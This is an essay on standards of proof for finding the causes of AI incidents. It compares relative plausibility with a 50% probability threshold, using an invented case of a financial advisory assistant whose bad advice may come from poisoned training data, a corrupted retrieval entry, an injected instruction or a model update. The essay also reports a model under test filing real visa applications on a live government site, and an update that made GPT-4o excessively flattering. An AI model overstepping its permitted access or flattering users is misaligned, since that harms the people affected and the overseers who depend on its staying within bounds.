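# Relative plausibility as a standard of proof for the causes of AI incidents

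## What has to be decided after an AI incident

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does harm, somebody has to work out how it happened, usually from incomplete records of a system that nobody fully understands. More than one explanation may fit those records. One approach is relative plausibility, a theory that legal scholars developed to describe how courts settle disputed facts. The decision-maker compares the explanations on offer and, in a civil case, finds for the side with the better one. The traditional alternative is to ask whether one explanation, taken alone, is more than 50% probable. The choice of approach can determine who pays for the harm and whether an inquiry names any cause at all.

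Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, illustrate the difficulty with an invented case. A regulated financial advisory firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's large language model, a program that learned from a vast body of examples to produce text. The assistant works from standing instructions (the system prompt), a searchable library of documents (the retrieval store) and the record of each customer's earlier conversations. It can also carry out transactions through a software tool, which has checks meant to block those the firm's policy forbids. Over a few weeks its advice goes wrong, and it starts recommending a fraudulent product. Eventually it makes an unauthorized transaction.

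Four rival causes could explain the change in its advice.

| Rival cause | How it would produce the bad advice | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Someone slipped examples favouring the product into the data for the model's later, specialised training | 0.40 |
| Corrupted retrieval entry | A false document in the retrieval store recommends the product, and the assistant repeats it | 0.25 |
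| Injected instruction | Text that the assistant read in the course of its work contained a hidden command, and the model followed it | 0.20 |
| Model update | The provider swapped in a new version of the model, which behaves differently | 0.15 |

The probabilities are illustrative; Dehghantanha and Homayoun give none. They represent the view of an investigator who has the firm's records but no evidence yet from inside the model. They add up to 1 on the assumption that exactly one of the four causes fully explains why the assistant favoured the product. The paper also lists a weakness in the transaction tool's authorization. It cannot explain weeks of bad advice, but it may explain why the payment went through, and it could combine with any of the four causes.

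Poisoned data is the best explanation here, well ahead of the next. On the same figures it is also more likely wrong than right.

### The legal terms

A standard of proof sets how strongly the evidence must support a claim before a decision-maker accepts it. A burden of proof determines which party loses if the evidence falls short. California's civil jury instructions, CACI (2003), distinguish the two: the judge must tell the jury which party bears the burden on each issue and what degree of proof that party must meet. Other legal texts distinguish them less clearly. Section 115 of the California Evidence Code, quoted in Wright's *Proving Causation* (2011), defines the burden of proof as an obligation to establish "a requisite degree of belief", which makes the standard part of the burden.

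The usual standard of proof in American civil cases is the preponderance of the evidence. English courts call theirs the balance of probabilities. Under the Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western United States, the evidence must persuade jurors that the claim is "more probably true than not true". Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which is a much higher standard.

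Judges disagree about whether "more probably true than not" means a numerical probability. Wright cites a survey in which 80 of 255 judges refused to name a probability that would satisfy the preponderance standard. Of the rest, about three-fifths chose something between 50% and 55%, and about two-fifths chose 60% or higher. German courts require a civil judge to reach a conviction that silences doubt for practical purposes. In 1998 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld a ruling against a patient who had shown a 70% statistical probability that prompt diagnosis would have prevented the injury. These differences matter for AI because, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out, the training, the hosting, the evidence and the parties may all be in different countries. The same evidence about the advisory assistant might be enough to win a case in one court but not in another.

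To obtain compensation, a claimant normally has to show that the defendant's conduct was a but-for cause of the injury, meaning that the injury would not have happened without it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study of how ordinary people assign causes when AI is involved, treats this as a fundamental requirement of liability. The poisoned examples in the training data were a but-for cause if, without them and with everything else unchanged, the client would not have lost the money. The weak authorization was also a but-for cause if a sound check would have stopped the payment.

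Real incidents have the same structure. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that the model was asked to fill out a practice form and found the real one when the practice version failed to load. The practice form's failure to load and the model's access to the live site were presumably both necessary for the applications to be filed, and somebody still has to decide which to call the cause.

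Finding the cause also doesn't settle who must pay. In negligence law, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, that the breach made a difference to the outcome, and that harm followed. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) builds these elements into an auditing system for groups of AI agents and robots, and separates involvement in an outcome from culpability for it. Suppose the advisory firm skipped a required review of its retrieval store, but nothing was wrong with the store. The firm breached a duty, but the breach didn't cause the harm. If the provider's update changed the advice even though the provider had tested it with all reasonable care, the provider caused the harm but may owe nothing in negligence. A contract or a stricter product liability rule might still make it pay.

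The probabilities also change when the question is which company the trouble began with, rather than what caused it. No single cause in the table reaches 0.50. But the provider holds the fine-tuning data and issues the updates, so the probability that the trouble began on the provider's side is 0.40 plus 0.15, or 0.55. A court that asked only where the trouble began could find against the provider on that point without knowing what went wrong, but it would still have to decide whether the provider had breached any duty.

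### Who needs the answer, and what a mistake costs

An incident investigator wants to stop the harm from happening again. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from safety work in fields such as aviation and look for a chain of causes, running from training and design choices through the conditions in which the agent worked to the error itself. The investigator does not have to settle on a single cause. If the provider only retrains the model on clean data, there is a 0.60 chance that the true cause is still at work. Purging the retrieval store as well lowers that chance to 0.35, and also blocking injected instructions lowers it to 0.15. Repairing the tool's authorization would help against unauthorized payments whatever the true cause, but would do nothing about the advice. For the investigator, stopping the search too early is a worse mistake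 than making a needless repair, which wastes some engineering time.

Regulators need causal findings for both reporting and enforcement, but the two require very different amounts of proof. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and in any event within 15 days of learning of the incident. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship, and within 10 days at the latest. The first report may be incomplete. An advisory assistant might well fall outside the Act's high-risk list, and the list is not yet in force. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the systems in the Act's Annex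 III. Article 73 still shows why a reporting rule cannot wait for proof, since the European Commission lists early detection of risks and quick action among the rule's aims. A missing report can leave other firms running the same faulty model, which is worse than the extra paperwork of an unnecessary one.

Article 73 also forbids the provider to alter the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it has first told the authorities. This can create a conflict between an investigator who wants to repair the system at once and a regulator who needs it left unaltered. The provider also carries out the required investigation, though it may have a large stake in the result. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, notes that the EU rules do not require an independent external investigation and recommends one for sufficiently serious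 incidents.

In the United States, classifying an AI incident can require a view on what caused it. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which is voluntary federal guidance, defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI.) The guidance's examples include unauthorized financial transactions. But the definition counts an action as instructed if it came from an adversary's injected prompt or from a backdoor that someone deliberately built into the model. The advisory assistant's transaction would be a control incident if an update had accidentally changed the model's behaviour, but not if the assistant had obeyed a hidden command.

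A mistake about the cause matters more when a regulator acts on it. If the regulator fines the provider over its training data when a document in the retrieval store caused the incident, it punishes the wrong company and leaves the hazard in place.

A civil court has fewer options than either. It cannot order four repairs as a precaution and usually cannot keep the case open until better evidence turns up, so it has to give judgment for one side. A wrong judgment makes either the defendant pay for a loss it did not cause or the client bear a loss that somebody else caused. The sum is the same either way, which is why some common-law lawyers, as Wright reports, defend a threshold just above 50% as the best way to minimise errors.

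That reasoning extends to the other decisions. Let *A* be the loss from acting on a cause that turns out to be false, and *B* the loss from failing to act on a cause that turns out to be true. If the cause has probability *p*, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*A* from acting and *pB* from not acting. Acting therefore has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *B*). In a claim for compensation, *A* and *B* are roughly equal, so the threshold is 0.50, and none of the four causes reaches it. If overlooking the true cause would lose the firm nine times as much as a needless repair, the threshold for repairs is 0.10, so all four repairs are justified even though none of the causes could be established in court. The formula assumes that someone can estimate the probabilities and losses, which is a lot to assume after a real incident.

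In practice, these decisions draw on the same documents. Hoefer observes that a candid report of what failed and what the engineers knew at the time can help prevent the next incident, but could be just as valuable to a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor. An investigator might write "most likely poisoned data" to tell the engineers where to start, and a year later the phrase could be an exhibit in a legal case. Aviation has ways of keeping safety findings separate from blame. For AI, GovAI proposes trials of safe harbor arrangements, which would give companies some protection for reporting early and frankly.

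### Why the system is opaque

Investigators of ordinary software can often read the program and find the faulty line. They cannot do this with the advisory assistant, because its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights adjusted in training, and no engineer wrote a rule about which products to recommend. Even the developer may be unable to say why a model changed. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious to OpenAI, which could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination. Asking the assistant for its reasons would not help much either. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for keeping evidence about AI agents, treats a system's stated rationale as something that needs explaining, not as testimony about the cause.

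Random variation also makes the cause harder to establish. An obvious test is replay, which means running the assistant again from the recorded circumstances with one suspected cause removed, to see whether the harm recurs. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose the assistant recommends the fraudulent product in 7 of 20 replays with the suspicious document in the store, and in 3 of 20 without it. If the document made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about one time in seven. More runs would help, provided that the model, its settings and the contents of the store have not changed. Du and Chen can promise exact replay only for a fixed copy of the model under tightly controlled conditions. For a model that runs on a provider's own servers, they offer statistical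 corroboration instead.

Different parties hold different evidence about an incident. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's case, the advisory firm has the logs, the prompts, the retrieval store and the record of the tool's actions, while the provider has the model's weights and the fine-tuning data. An outside regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over, and later learns that the provider has already updated the model, so the version behind the harm is no longer in service. The paper grades each party's conclusions by that party's access to the system. More worryingly, it observes that the evidence that could best explain an incident is often the hardest for the party first affected to obtain. Official guidance does not yet reflect this division of evidence. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from the US standards agency, still lists the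 responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

### Whether to accept the best explanation

An investigator, a regulator or a court may therefore have to decide whether to accept the best available explanation as the cause when the figures are roughly those in the table.

If the answer is yes, the decision-maker finds that poisoned data was the cause, because it is 1.6 times as probable as its nearest rival and nobody has offered a better account. That finding has a 60% chance of being false, and it may be against a company that did nothing wrong. If the answer is no, the inquiry ends without identifying a cause, and the loss falls on the defrauded client, who carries the burden of proof and has no access to the provider's training records.

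## The case for choosing the best available explanation

People who would accept the leading explanation, and so find that poisoned data was the cause, start from ordinary reasoning. People often believe something because it would explain what they have noticed. A householder who hears scratching in the wall, finds droppings and misses some cheese concludes that there is a mouse. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Pardo and Allen (2008) argue in *Juridical Proof and the Best Explanation* that trials already use this kind of inference, and they defend the practice.

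### How the comparison works

At a trial, the parties put forward most of the explanations. The claimant offers an account of events that includes every element the law requires for the claim, and the defendant offers one that lacks at least one element. Jurors, or a judge sitting alone, may also construct their own account. The fact-finder then chooses among these accounts. Other things being equal, an explanation is better if it is consistent, covers more of the evidence, is simpler, fits what people already know about the world and doesn't rest on ad hoc assumptions. Allen and Stein (2013), in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, give a similar list and add that a good account states causes. No formula combines these criteria, so the fact-finder has to judge, for example, whether a gain in simplicity outweighs a loss in coverage.

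An explanation also has to answer the right question. Pardo and Allen give the example of a necklace found in a maid's pocket. "The maid stole it" is a good explanation if everyone agrees there was a theft and the dispute is over who did it, but a weaker one if the maid says the necklace was a gift. Similarly, poisoned data may explain why the advisory assistant favoured this product over others, but not why the payment went through when a check should have stopped it. In court, the law and the points in dispute determine how much detail an explanation needs. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), for example, a claimant can win with an explanation as general as "something the defendant did caused my injury".

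Under the preponderance standard, the better explanation wins, even if both sides' explanations fit important evidence poorly. If the two are equally good, or there is too little evidence to tell them apart, the party with the burden of proof loses. The theory's supporters differ slightly on narrow leads. Pardo and Allen would find for whichever explanation is better. Allen and Stein expect the best explanation to win by a wide margin and use the burden of proof as a tiebreaker when it doesn't. In the illustrative figures, poisoned data leads the corrupted retrieval entry by 1.6 to 1, which would be enough for Pardo and Allen but perhaps not for Allen and Stein.

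Pardo and Allen argue that a court should compare the parties' explanations, rather than ask only how probable the claimant's account is, because the parties never present every possibility. A defendant who argued "I didn't do it, but if I did it was self-defence, and if it wasn't self-defence I was insane" would convince nobody. So the claimant's account might have a probability of 0.4 and two defences 0.1 each, with the remaining 0.4 spread over explanations that nobody offered. On an absolute threshold the defendant wins, which Pardo and Allen call perverse. But whether the claimant should win depends on the explanations nobody offered. If the defendant is liable in half of them, the probability of liability is 0.6 and the claimant should win, but if the defendant is liable in none, a judgment for the claimant is wrong 60% of the time. Critics of the theory raise this problem of numerous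 rivals, and also doubt that a court should accept a poor explanation merely because the others are worse.

The comparison puts some pressure on defendants to offer an explanation of their own. A defendant may only deny the claim, but Allen and Stein observe that this almost never happens, since a plausible story tends to win when there is no competing one. If the defrauded client sued the model's provider, the provider would take a risk by replying only that nobody can prove what changed its model.

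Higher standards of proof require more than the most plausible explanation. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence for some serious civil allegations, such as fraud. Pardo and Allen take this to mean that the claimant's explanation must be clearly and convincingly more plausible than any that favours the other side. In a criminal case, they would allow a conviction only if there is a plausible explanation consistent with guilt and no plausible explanation consistent with innocence. Suppose prosecutors charged an engineer with planting the poisoned examples, on the evidence that the advice had changed. The engineer should be acquitted, because the corrupted retrieval entry would be a plausible innocent explanation.

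Pardo and Allen admit that "sufficiently plausible" is vague, but they attribute this to the legal standards, and ask whether 58% or 72% would count as clear and convincing. Tuzet (2019) also defends the theory on this point, arguing that fact-finders need only ask whether the best explanation meets the relevant standard. This defence requires fact-finders to judge how plausible an explanation is in itself, as well as how it ranks against others. If they can do that in a criminal court, it isn't obvious why they should only rank explanations in a civil one.

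### Claims with more than one element

A claimant usually has to prove several things, called the elements of the claim, and judges tell jurors to test each one against the standard of proof. Cheng gives the example of a car crash in which the injured woman says that the other driver was speeding and that the crash hurt her neck. The driver says that he wasn't speeding and that her injury is an old one. Suppose the evidence makes each of her allegations 0.7 probable and the two are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't affect the probability of the other. Each allegation passes the 0.5 threshold, but the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, so she loses if the absolute threshold applies to her claim as a whole.

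This is the conjunction problem, and it gets worse as the number of elements grows. Pardo and Allen calculate that for a whole claim to reach a probability of 0.5, a claimant must prove two independent elements to about 0.71 each, three to 0.79 or four to 0.84. Requiring each element separately to exceed 0.5 also gives odd results. A claimant who proves two elements to 0.6 each wins, though the whole claim has a probability of only 0.36. A claimant who proves one to 0.9 and the other to exactly 0.5 loses, though the whole claim has a higher probability, 0.45. A negligence claim over an AI system could easily run into the problem, since duty, breach, causation and harm are separate elements.

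Pardo and Allen avoid the multiplication by having the fact-finder choose the best account of the whole event and only then check whether it contains all the elements. In a reply to the theory's defenders, Schwartz and Sober deny that this avoids the problem. One reason to doubt that it does is that an account containing both elements cannot be more probable than the two elements together. If the woman's story has a probability of 0.49, calling it the most plausible doesn't raise that probability.

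Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, proposes a different probabilistic test, in which a court divides the probability of the claimant's story by that of the defendant's and finds for the claimant if the ratio is greater than 1. If a woman sues a driver who could win in three different ways, the court compares her story with each of his alternatives separately instead of adding their probabilities together.

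| What happened | Probability | Claimant's 0.49 divided by this |
|---|---|---|
| He was speeding and the crash caused the injury | 0.49 | 1.0 |
| He was speeding, but the injury is old | 0.21 | 2.3 |
| He was not speeding, but the crash caused the injury | 0.21 | 2.3 |
| He was not speeding and the injury is old | 0.09 | 5.4 |

The claimant wins if her story is more probable than every alternative. Cheng derives this test by weighing the expected costs of error, as in the earlier calculation of when to act on a suspected cause. If *c*₁ is the cost of wrongly finding for the claimant, *c*₂ the cost of wrongly finding for the defendant, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ the probabilities of their stories, the claimant should win whenever *q*₁/*q*₂ is greater than *c*₁/*c*₂. Civil courts treat the two mistakes as equally bad, so the threshold is 1. If the defendant's story is just that the claimant's is false,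 this becomes the familiar rule that the claimant's story must have a probability above 0.5.

The derivation considers only two possibilities, however, and the crash has four. Over all four, a finding for the woman is wrong with probability 0.51 and a finding for the driver with probability 0.49, so a court that wanted only to minimise errors would narrowly prefer the driver. Cheng instead justifies taking the alternatives one at a time on the ground that the legal system wants the jury to arrive at a single narrative of what happened. He concedes that a focus on stories is almost certainly not the best rule if trials exist to maximise social welfare. The concession matters more for claims with many elements. With ten independent elements, each 0.7 probable, the claimant's account is still at least 2.3 times as probable as any specific alternative, although the chance that all ten are true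 is below 3%.

Cheng's result also depends on the elements being independent. If two elements are each 0.6 probable but tend to exclude each other, the probability that both are true might be only 0.2, while the probability that only the first is true and the probability that only the second is true would each be 0.4. The claimant would have proved each element, but their full account would be less probable than two of the alternatives. Allen and Stein accept that Cheng's test removes the paradox, but object that it ignores the consequences of suppressing the probabilities of opposing scenarios. A critic could make much the same objection to relative plausibility.

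### Why a bare statistic may not be enough

In some well-known hypothetical cases, a claim is more than 50% likely to be true, but most people still think it should fail. In one, a thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 have paid. The organisers sue a randomly chosen spectator for the price of a ticket, and the probability that this person didn't pay is 0.501. In another, a bus forces a motorist off the road at night, and all she can see is that it is blue. She sues the Blue Bus Company, which runs 80% of the blue buses in town. The second example is based on *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a 1945 Massachusetts case in which the claimant lost even though the defendant operated the only bus franchise on the street.

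Allen and Stein explain the reluctance by asking whether the evidence would have been different if the claim were false. The company's 80% share would be the same whichever bus was on the road that night, so it doesn't help explain this accident. A passer-by's testimony that the bus had the company's name on it is different, because the passer-by would probably not have said so if the bus belonged to someone else.

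Cheng reaches the same result with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claimant's story is true, divided by its probability if the defendant's story is true. He assumes that a civil court should treat the parties as level before it hears any evidence. The market share is about equally probable on either story, so the ratio is about 1, the parties remain level and the claimant loses. Cheng acknowledges that the ratio would still be 1 if 999 of the 1,000 spectators had not paid, even though most people would then let the organisers recover their money.

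Pardo and Allen also object to bare statistics because every event belongs to many classes. Green taxis may make up 85% of a city's fleet while blue ones make up 85% of the taxis on the street where the accident happened. Suppose a register of AI incidents showed that corrupted documents caused 70% of the cases in which an assistant began to promote a fraudulent product. Among assistants built on this provider's model, the figure might be 20%. Neither figure would change if this firm's retrieval store were clean. A log showing that the assistant retrieved a false document just before recommending the product would be evidence about this incident.

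The argument is a good reason not to hold the advisory firm liable based on the register alone. It is much less persuasive as advice to an investigator, who has to decide where to look first and would be foolish to ignore the 70%.

### Whether jurors reason this way

Supporters of relative plausibility say that it describes what fact-finders already do, and their main evidence is the story model of the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie. In this model, jurors turn the evidence into a story, learn the possible verdicts from the judge and choose the verdict that best matches the story. Pennington and Hastie tested the model in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (1986) on people from jury pools, each of whom reached a verdict alone. Looking back on this research in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, they report that almost every mock juror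 reasoned this way, though a few skipped some steps.

Two later experiments examined how stories affect jurors' memories and verdicts. In the first, as OnFiction's *juries and stories* (2011) recounts, people who had voted not guilty remembered more of the statements that belonged to the defence's story. They also "remembered" more statements that they had never heard but could have inferred from it. In the second, Pennington and Hastie changed only the order of the evidence. According to Get Revising's *pennington and hastie order of testimony*, a set of study cards, 130 students each listened alone to one of four versions of a taped trial. Each side's evidence came either in the order of its story or witness by witness, as at a real trial. When only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, 78% voted guilty. Guilty verdicts were rarest when only the defence's evidence was in story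 order.

The experiment supports the claim that jurors decide through stories, but it also casts doubt on that method. The evidence was the same in every condition, and a sound way of finding facts should not give different answers when the order of the evidence changes. After an AI incident, the provider often writes the first connected account of what happened, while the injured person has scattered screenshots and emails. The provider's account may seem more plausible partly because it is easier to follow.

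The story model also differs from relative plausibility in making confidence in a story depend partly on its uniqueness. In Hastie and Pennington (1996), *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, a story's acceptability depends on its coverage of the evidence and its coherence, which combines consistency, plausibility and completeness. But when several coherent stories fit the evidence, belief in any one of them falls. Jurors who behaved as the model predicts might therefore pick poisoned data as the best story and still not be confident in it, since three others fit the firm's records.

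In 2019 a journal of evidence law published Allen and Pardo's new defence of the theory, together with twenty commentaries. Simon (2019), in *Thin empirics*, tended to agree with their conclusion but not with how they reached it. He pointed out that they called their claim empirical but offered no testable hypotheses or data, and that the story model was too narrow to support a general theory of legal fact-finding. He also warned that people who judge evidence as a whole distort it. As they come to favour one conclusion, they may dismiss evidence that should have raised a doubt, and may become confident in a view they first held hesitantly.

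Hastie's assessment in *The case for relative plausibility theory* (2019) is especially important because his own experiments are the theory's main support. He called the theory the most valid description of how jurors reason, "though sketchy", and thought the case made for it had not covered enough of the behavioural research. He still preferred Bayesian methods, which update the probability of a claim as evidence comes in, as a guide to how people *should* reason. Those methods had been applied to many realistically complex problems of evidence, while relative plausibility had no comparable record.

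*Clarifying relative plausibility* (Allen and Pardo, 2019) replied to the commentaries and maintained that evidence scholarship was shifting towards explanation and that relative plausibility was the best account of legal proof. In *Naturalized Epistemology and the Law of Evidence Revisited*, Allen later responded to the criticism that the theory had little evidence behind it by criticising rival theories on the same grounds. In his view, they rely on "weird hypotheticals" and intuitions about them. That may be a fair criticism of hypotheticals such as the rodeo case, but it doesn't supply the missing data. Pennington and Hastie studied mainly criminal trials, and their results are decent evidence of how a jury would approach an AI case but weak evidence that it would get the answer right. Experiments on how people assign causes to AI are a separate line of research.

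### Plausibility as odds

Relative plausibility and probabilistic theories of proof may describe the same thing. Gelbach (2019), in *It's all relative*, found relative plausibility attractive as a description of fact-finding and saw no conflict between it and the leading probabilistic theories. Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, develops this into a full reconciliation, using the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the task a system performs and its method of performing it. Putting numbers in order, for example, is a task, and a particular sorting procedure is one method. Lazic argues that relative plausibility describes a court's task, which is to compare explanations, and that probability theory supplies a method.

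The argument turns on a result that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. Suppose that a fact-finder represents degrees of plausibility by numbers and wants to avoid contradictions. Evidence that favours one explanation should raise its relative plausibility, irrelevant evidence should change nothing, and considering the motive before the opportunity should lead to the same place as considering them the other way round. Cox showed that any numbers that meet such conditions can be rescaled so that they follow the rules of probability. Relative plausibility then becomes what statisticians call the posterior odds:

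P(*H*₁ | *E*) / P(*H*₂ | *E*) = [P(*E* | *H*₁) / P(*E* | *H*₂)] × [P(*H*₁) / P(*H*₂)]

*H*₁ and *H*₂ are the two explanations and *E* is the evidence. The left-hand side is how many times more probable one explanation is than the other, given the evidence. The right-hand side is the odds before the evidence multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The explanations must exclude each other but need not cover every possibility. The defence must offer a specific alternative, not just a denial.

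Lazic also includes Pardo and Allen's criteria in the formula. Background knowledge affects every probability in it. He lowers the plausibility of needlessly complicated explanations. If the defence blames a murder on six unconnected people acting together, for example, he suggests dividing that explanation's plausibility by at least 15, the number of pairs among the six. To account for gaps in the evidence, he raises the likelihood ratio to a power *c* between 0 and 1, which pulls it towards 1.

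The theory's defenders could answer in several ways. Pardo and Allen already accepted that explanation and probability can be compatible, but held that explanation comes first. A fact-finder can judge how probable the logs would be if the training data were poisoned only by considering how well poisoning would explain them. The penalty of 15 seems to be an example, since it puts a number on a judgment the fact-finder had already made. Defenders could also reject the starting assumption. Under the civil standard, a juror only has to decide which explanation is better, and may be able to do that without knowing how much better it is. Some pairs of explanations may even be impossible to rank, which a single numerical scale doesn't allow.

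Lazic's account is weaker on gaps in the evidence. If the odds start even, a likelihood ratio of 3 with *c* at 0.5 becomes about 1.7, which is still more than 1. No value of *c* above zero can change the winner, so under the civil standard missing evidence would never make a party lose. Pardo and Allen handle this better, because they find against the party with the burden of proof when the evidence is too thin to separate the explanations. Lazic's answer to the conjunction problem is also too generous to the claimant. He multiplies 0.7/0.3 by itself to get odds of 5.4 to 1, but this compares the claimant's story only with the alternative in which both elements are false. Against an alternative in which only one element is false, the odds are 2.3 to 1.

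The formula is still useful for checking the main problem raised by the jury experiments. If a fact-finder's conclusion depends on the order of the evidence, it breaks one of Cox's conditions, and the formula makes the mistake visible. *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism*, another of the 2019 commentaries, sensibly recommends relative plausibility as a model of how advocates present cases and jurors take them in, and probability as a tool for analysing relevance and prejudice. But the formula can't be used to decide which standard of proof to apply. Odds of 1.6 to 1 are the same whether the two explanations have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.25 or of 0.60 and 0.375, and only in the second case would the more probable explanation pass an absolute threshold such as 0.5.

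### Poisoned data against the corrupted entry

Suppose a closer search of the advisory firm's records shows that a document recommending the fraudulent product entered the retrieval store in the week the advice changed. But in a third of the conversations in which the assistant recommended the product, it never retrieved that document.

| Criterion | Poisoned fine-tuning data | Corrupted retrieval entry |
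|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Accounts for all the bad advice, but not for the document | Accounts for the document and its timing, but leaves a third of the bad advice unexplained |
| Simplicity | Needs a coincidence, or a second act by the same fraudster, to explain the document | Needs another route by which the recommendation reached the remaining conversations |
| Fit with background knowledge | Someone must have got at the provider's training data | Someone must have been able to add a document to the firm's store |

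Neither explanation is better on every criterion, but the table shows what to check next. The assistant also uses records of each customer's earlier conversations. If all the customers in the unexplained third had previously received advice based on the document, their saved conversations could have carried the recommendation forward, and the corrupted entry would explain their cases too. If some were new customers with no history, saved conversations can't explain their cases, and poisoned data becomes more plausible. The firm can check this in its own files, without access to the model's weights.

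The main benefit of the procedure is that it makes the investigator write down what each explanation fails to explain, which usually suggests a test. It also works before anyone has a complete list of causes or a probability for each. *Relative plausibility and a prescriptive theory of evidence assessment* (2019) considers the theory as a basis for advice to fact-finders and argues that such advice must be natural and simple to succeed. An engineer could fill in the table on the first day. But Simon's warning also applies to engineers, and an engineer who already favours poisoned data as the explanation may find reasons to discount the saved conversations. Writing down each explanation's predictions before opening the files would make that harder.

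Suppose that all the customers in the unexplained third had received the document's advice before, and that the new evidence as a whole is four times as probable under the corrupted-entry explanation as under the poisoned-data explanation. The odds then shift from 1.6 to 1 in favour of poisoned data to 2.5 to 1 in favour of the corrupted entry. A client who had sued the provider over its training data would have satisfied Pardo and Allen's test before the search but would no longer do so.

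The corrupted entry's new probability depends on the two causes left out of the comparison, an injected instruction and a model update. If the new evidence counts against both as heavily as it does against poisoned data, the probability of the corrupted entry rises from 0.25 to 0.57, which also passes the absolute threshold. If an injected instruction would explain the evidence as well as the corrupted entry does, the corrupted entry is still the best explanation, with a probability of 0.43.

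## The case for requiring more than 50% probability, or finding nothing proved

Defenders of an absolute threshold think a court should not accept an explanation merely because it is more plausible than its rivals. They would have the court find a claim not proved unless it is more than 50% probable, even if the defendant has offered no better explanation.

### Counting the mistakes

The argument depends on the earlier calculation of expected losses. If a court has two possible verdicts and regards both kinds of mistake as equally bad, no rule using the same evidence does better on average than a threshold of 0.5.

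Suppose a thousand defrauded clients sue the providers of their advisers' models, each alleging that poisoned fine-tuning data caused the bad advice. If the illustrative figures fit every case, about 400 of the allegations are true. A court that accepts the best explanation finds for all the clients and is wrong in about 600 cases, while a court that requires more than 50% probability dismisses all the claims and is wrong in about 400. At $100,000 a claim, the first court leaves about $60 million with the wrong party and the second about $40 million.

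Comparing explanations in pairs makes this easy to miss. Poisoned data is much more probable than each of its three rivals, but not than all three together, and the problem gets worse as the list grows. An explanation that is twice as probable as each of three rivals has a probability of 2/5, or 40%. With nine such rivals, it is still twice as probable as each one, but its probability is only 2/11, or 18%.

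The ranking also depends on how finely the investigator divides the causes. If the fine-tuning data came from two suppliers, each equally likely to be the source of the poisoned examples, the investigator could list them as separate explanations with a probability of 0.20 each. The corrupted entry, at 0.25, would then be the best explanation, although nothing about the incident had changed. The 50% threshold avoids this, because the probability that the data were poisoned is 0.40 on either list.

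The argument assumes that the probabilities are roughly right, so that about 40% of the allegations rated at 0.40 turn out to be true. Nobody has a record of AI incidents good enough to check that. The argument also does not consider who suffers from the mistakes. In the example, all 400 mistakes made under the threshold fall on defrauded clients. Someone who thinks those are worse than 600 mistakes against providers is entitled to reject the threshold, but does not then regard the two kinds of mistake as equally bad.

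### Grouping causes by who answers for them

In 150 of the 600 cases with clean data, the provider's update caused the bad advice. A client who could rely on either cause would therefore pass the threshold, with a probability of 0.55. Whether the client can rely on either depends on what the law requires them to prove.

| What the client has to prove | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data was the cause | 0.40 | 0.40 |
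| The cause was on the provider's side | 0.40 + 0.15 | 0.55 |
| The same, where the provider also answers for a model that obeys injected instructions | 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.20 | 0.75 |
| The provider's carelessness was the cause | (0.40 × 0.75) + (0.15 × 0.60) | 0.39 |

The last row assumes a 75% chance that the provider was careless if the data were poisoned, and a 60% chance if the update was the cause. On the same evidence, the client wins under the second and third rules and loses under the others. A 50% threshold is therefore much harder to meet in a negligence claim than in a claim that requires only a defective product.

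English courts already group causes in this way when a machine burns and nobody can find the fault. In the High Court case *Nash v Volkswagen Financial Services* (2023), a man's nearly new car, acquired on hire purchase, caught fire about an hour after he parked it. Neither side's expert could identify a specific defect. The trial judge accepted that he didn't need to identify one, but he still had to find that some fault in the car, known or unknown, had more likely than not started the fire. He could not, so the claim failed. The claimant in *Hufford v Samsung Electronics (UK) Ltd* similarly argued that an appliance that catches fire in normal use is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and is therefore defective. The dispute was then over whether the fire had started inside or outside the appliance.

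A combined probability of 0.55 that the trouble began with the provider is much less useful to an investigator than to a court, which can stop once it knows who is liable. The investigator has to go on looking for the mechanism, because cleaning the training data and withdrawing the update are different repairs and engineers need to know which to make. An honest interim report might still say "poisoned data or the update". The philosopher Jonah Schupbach gives the example of a disease that can come from genes, the environment or both. A doctor who cannot tell which applies to a patient would do better to conclude that it is one of the three than to pick one.

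### Several explanations offered as one

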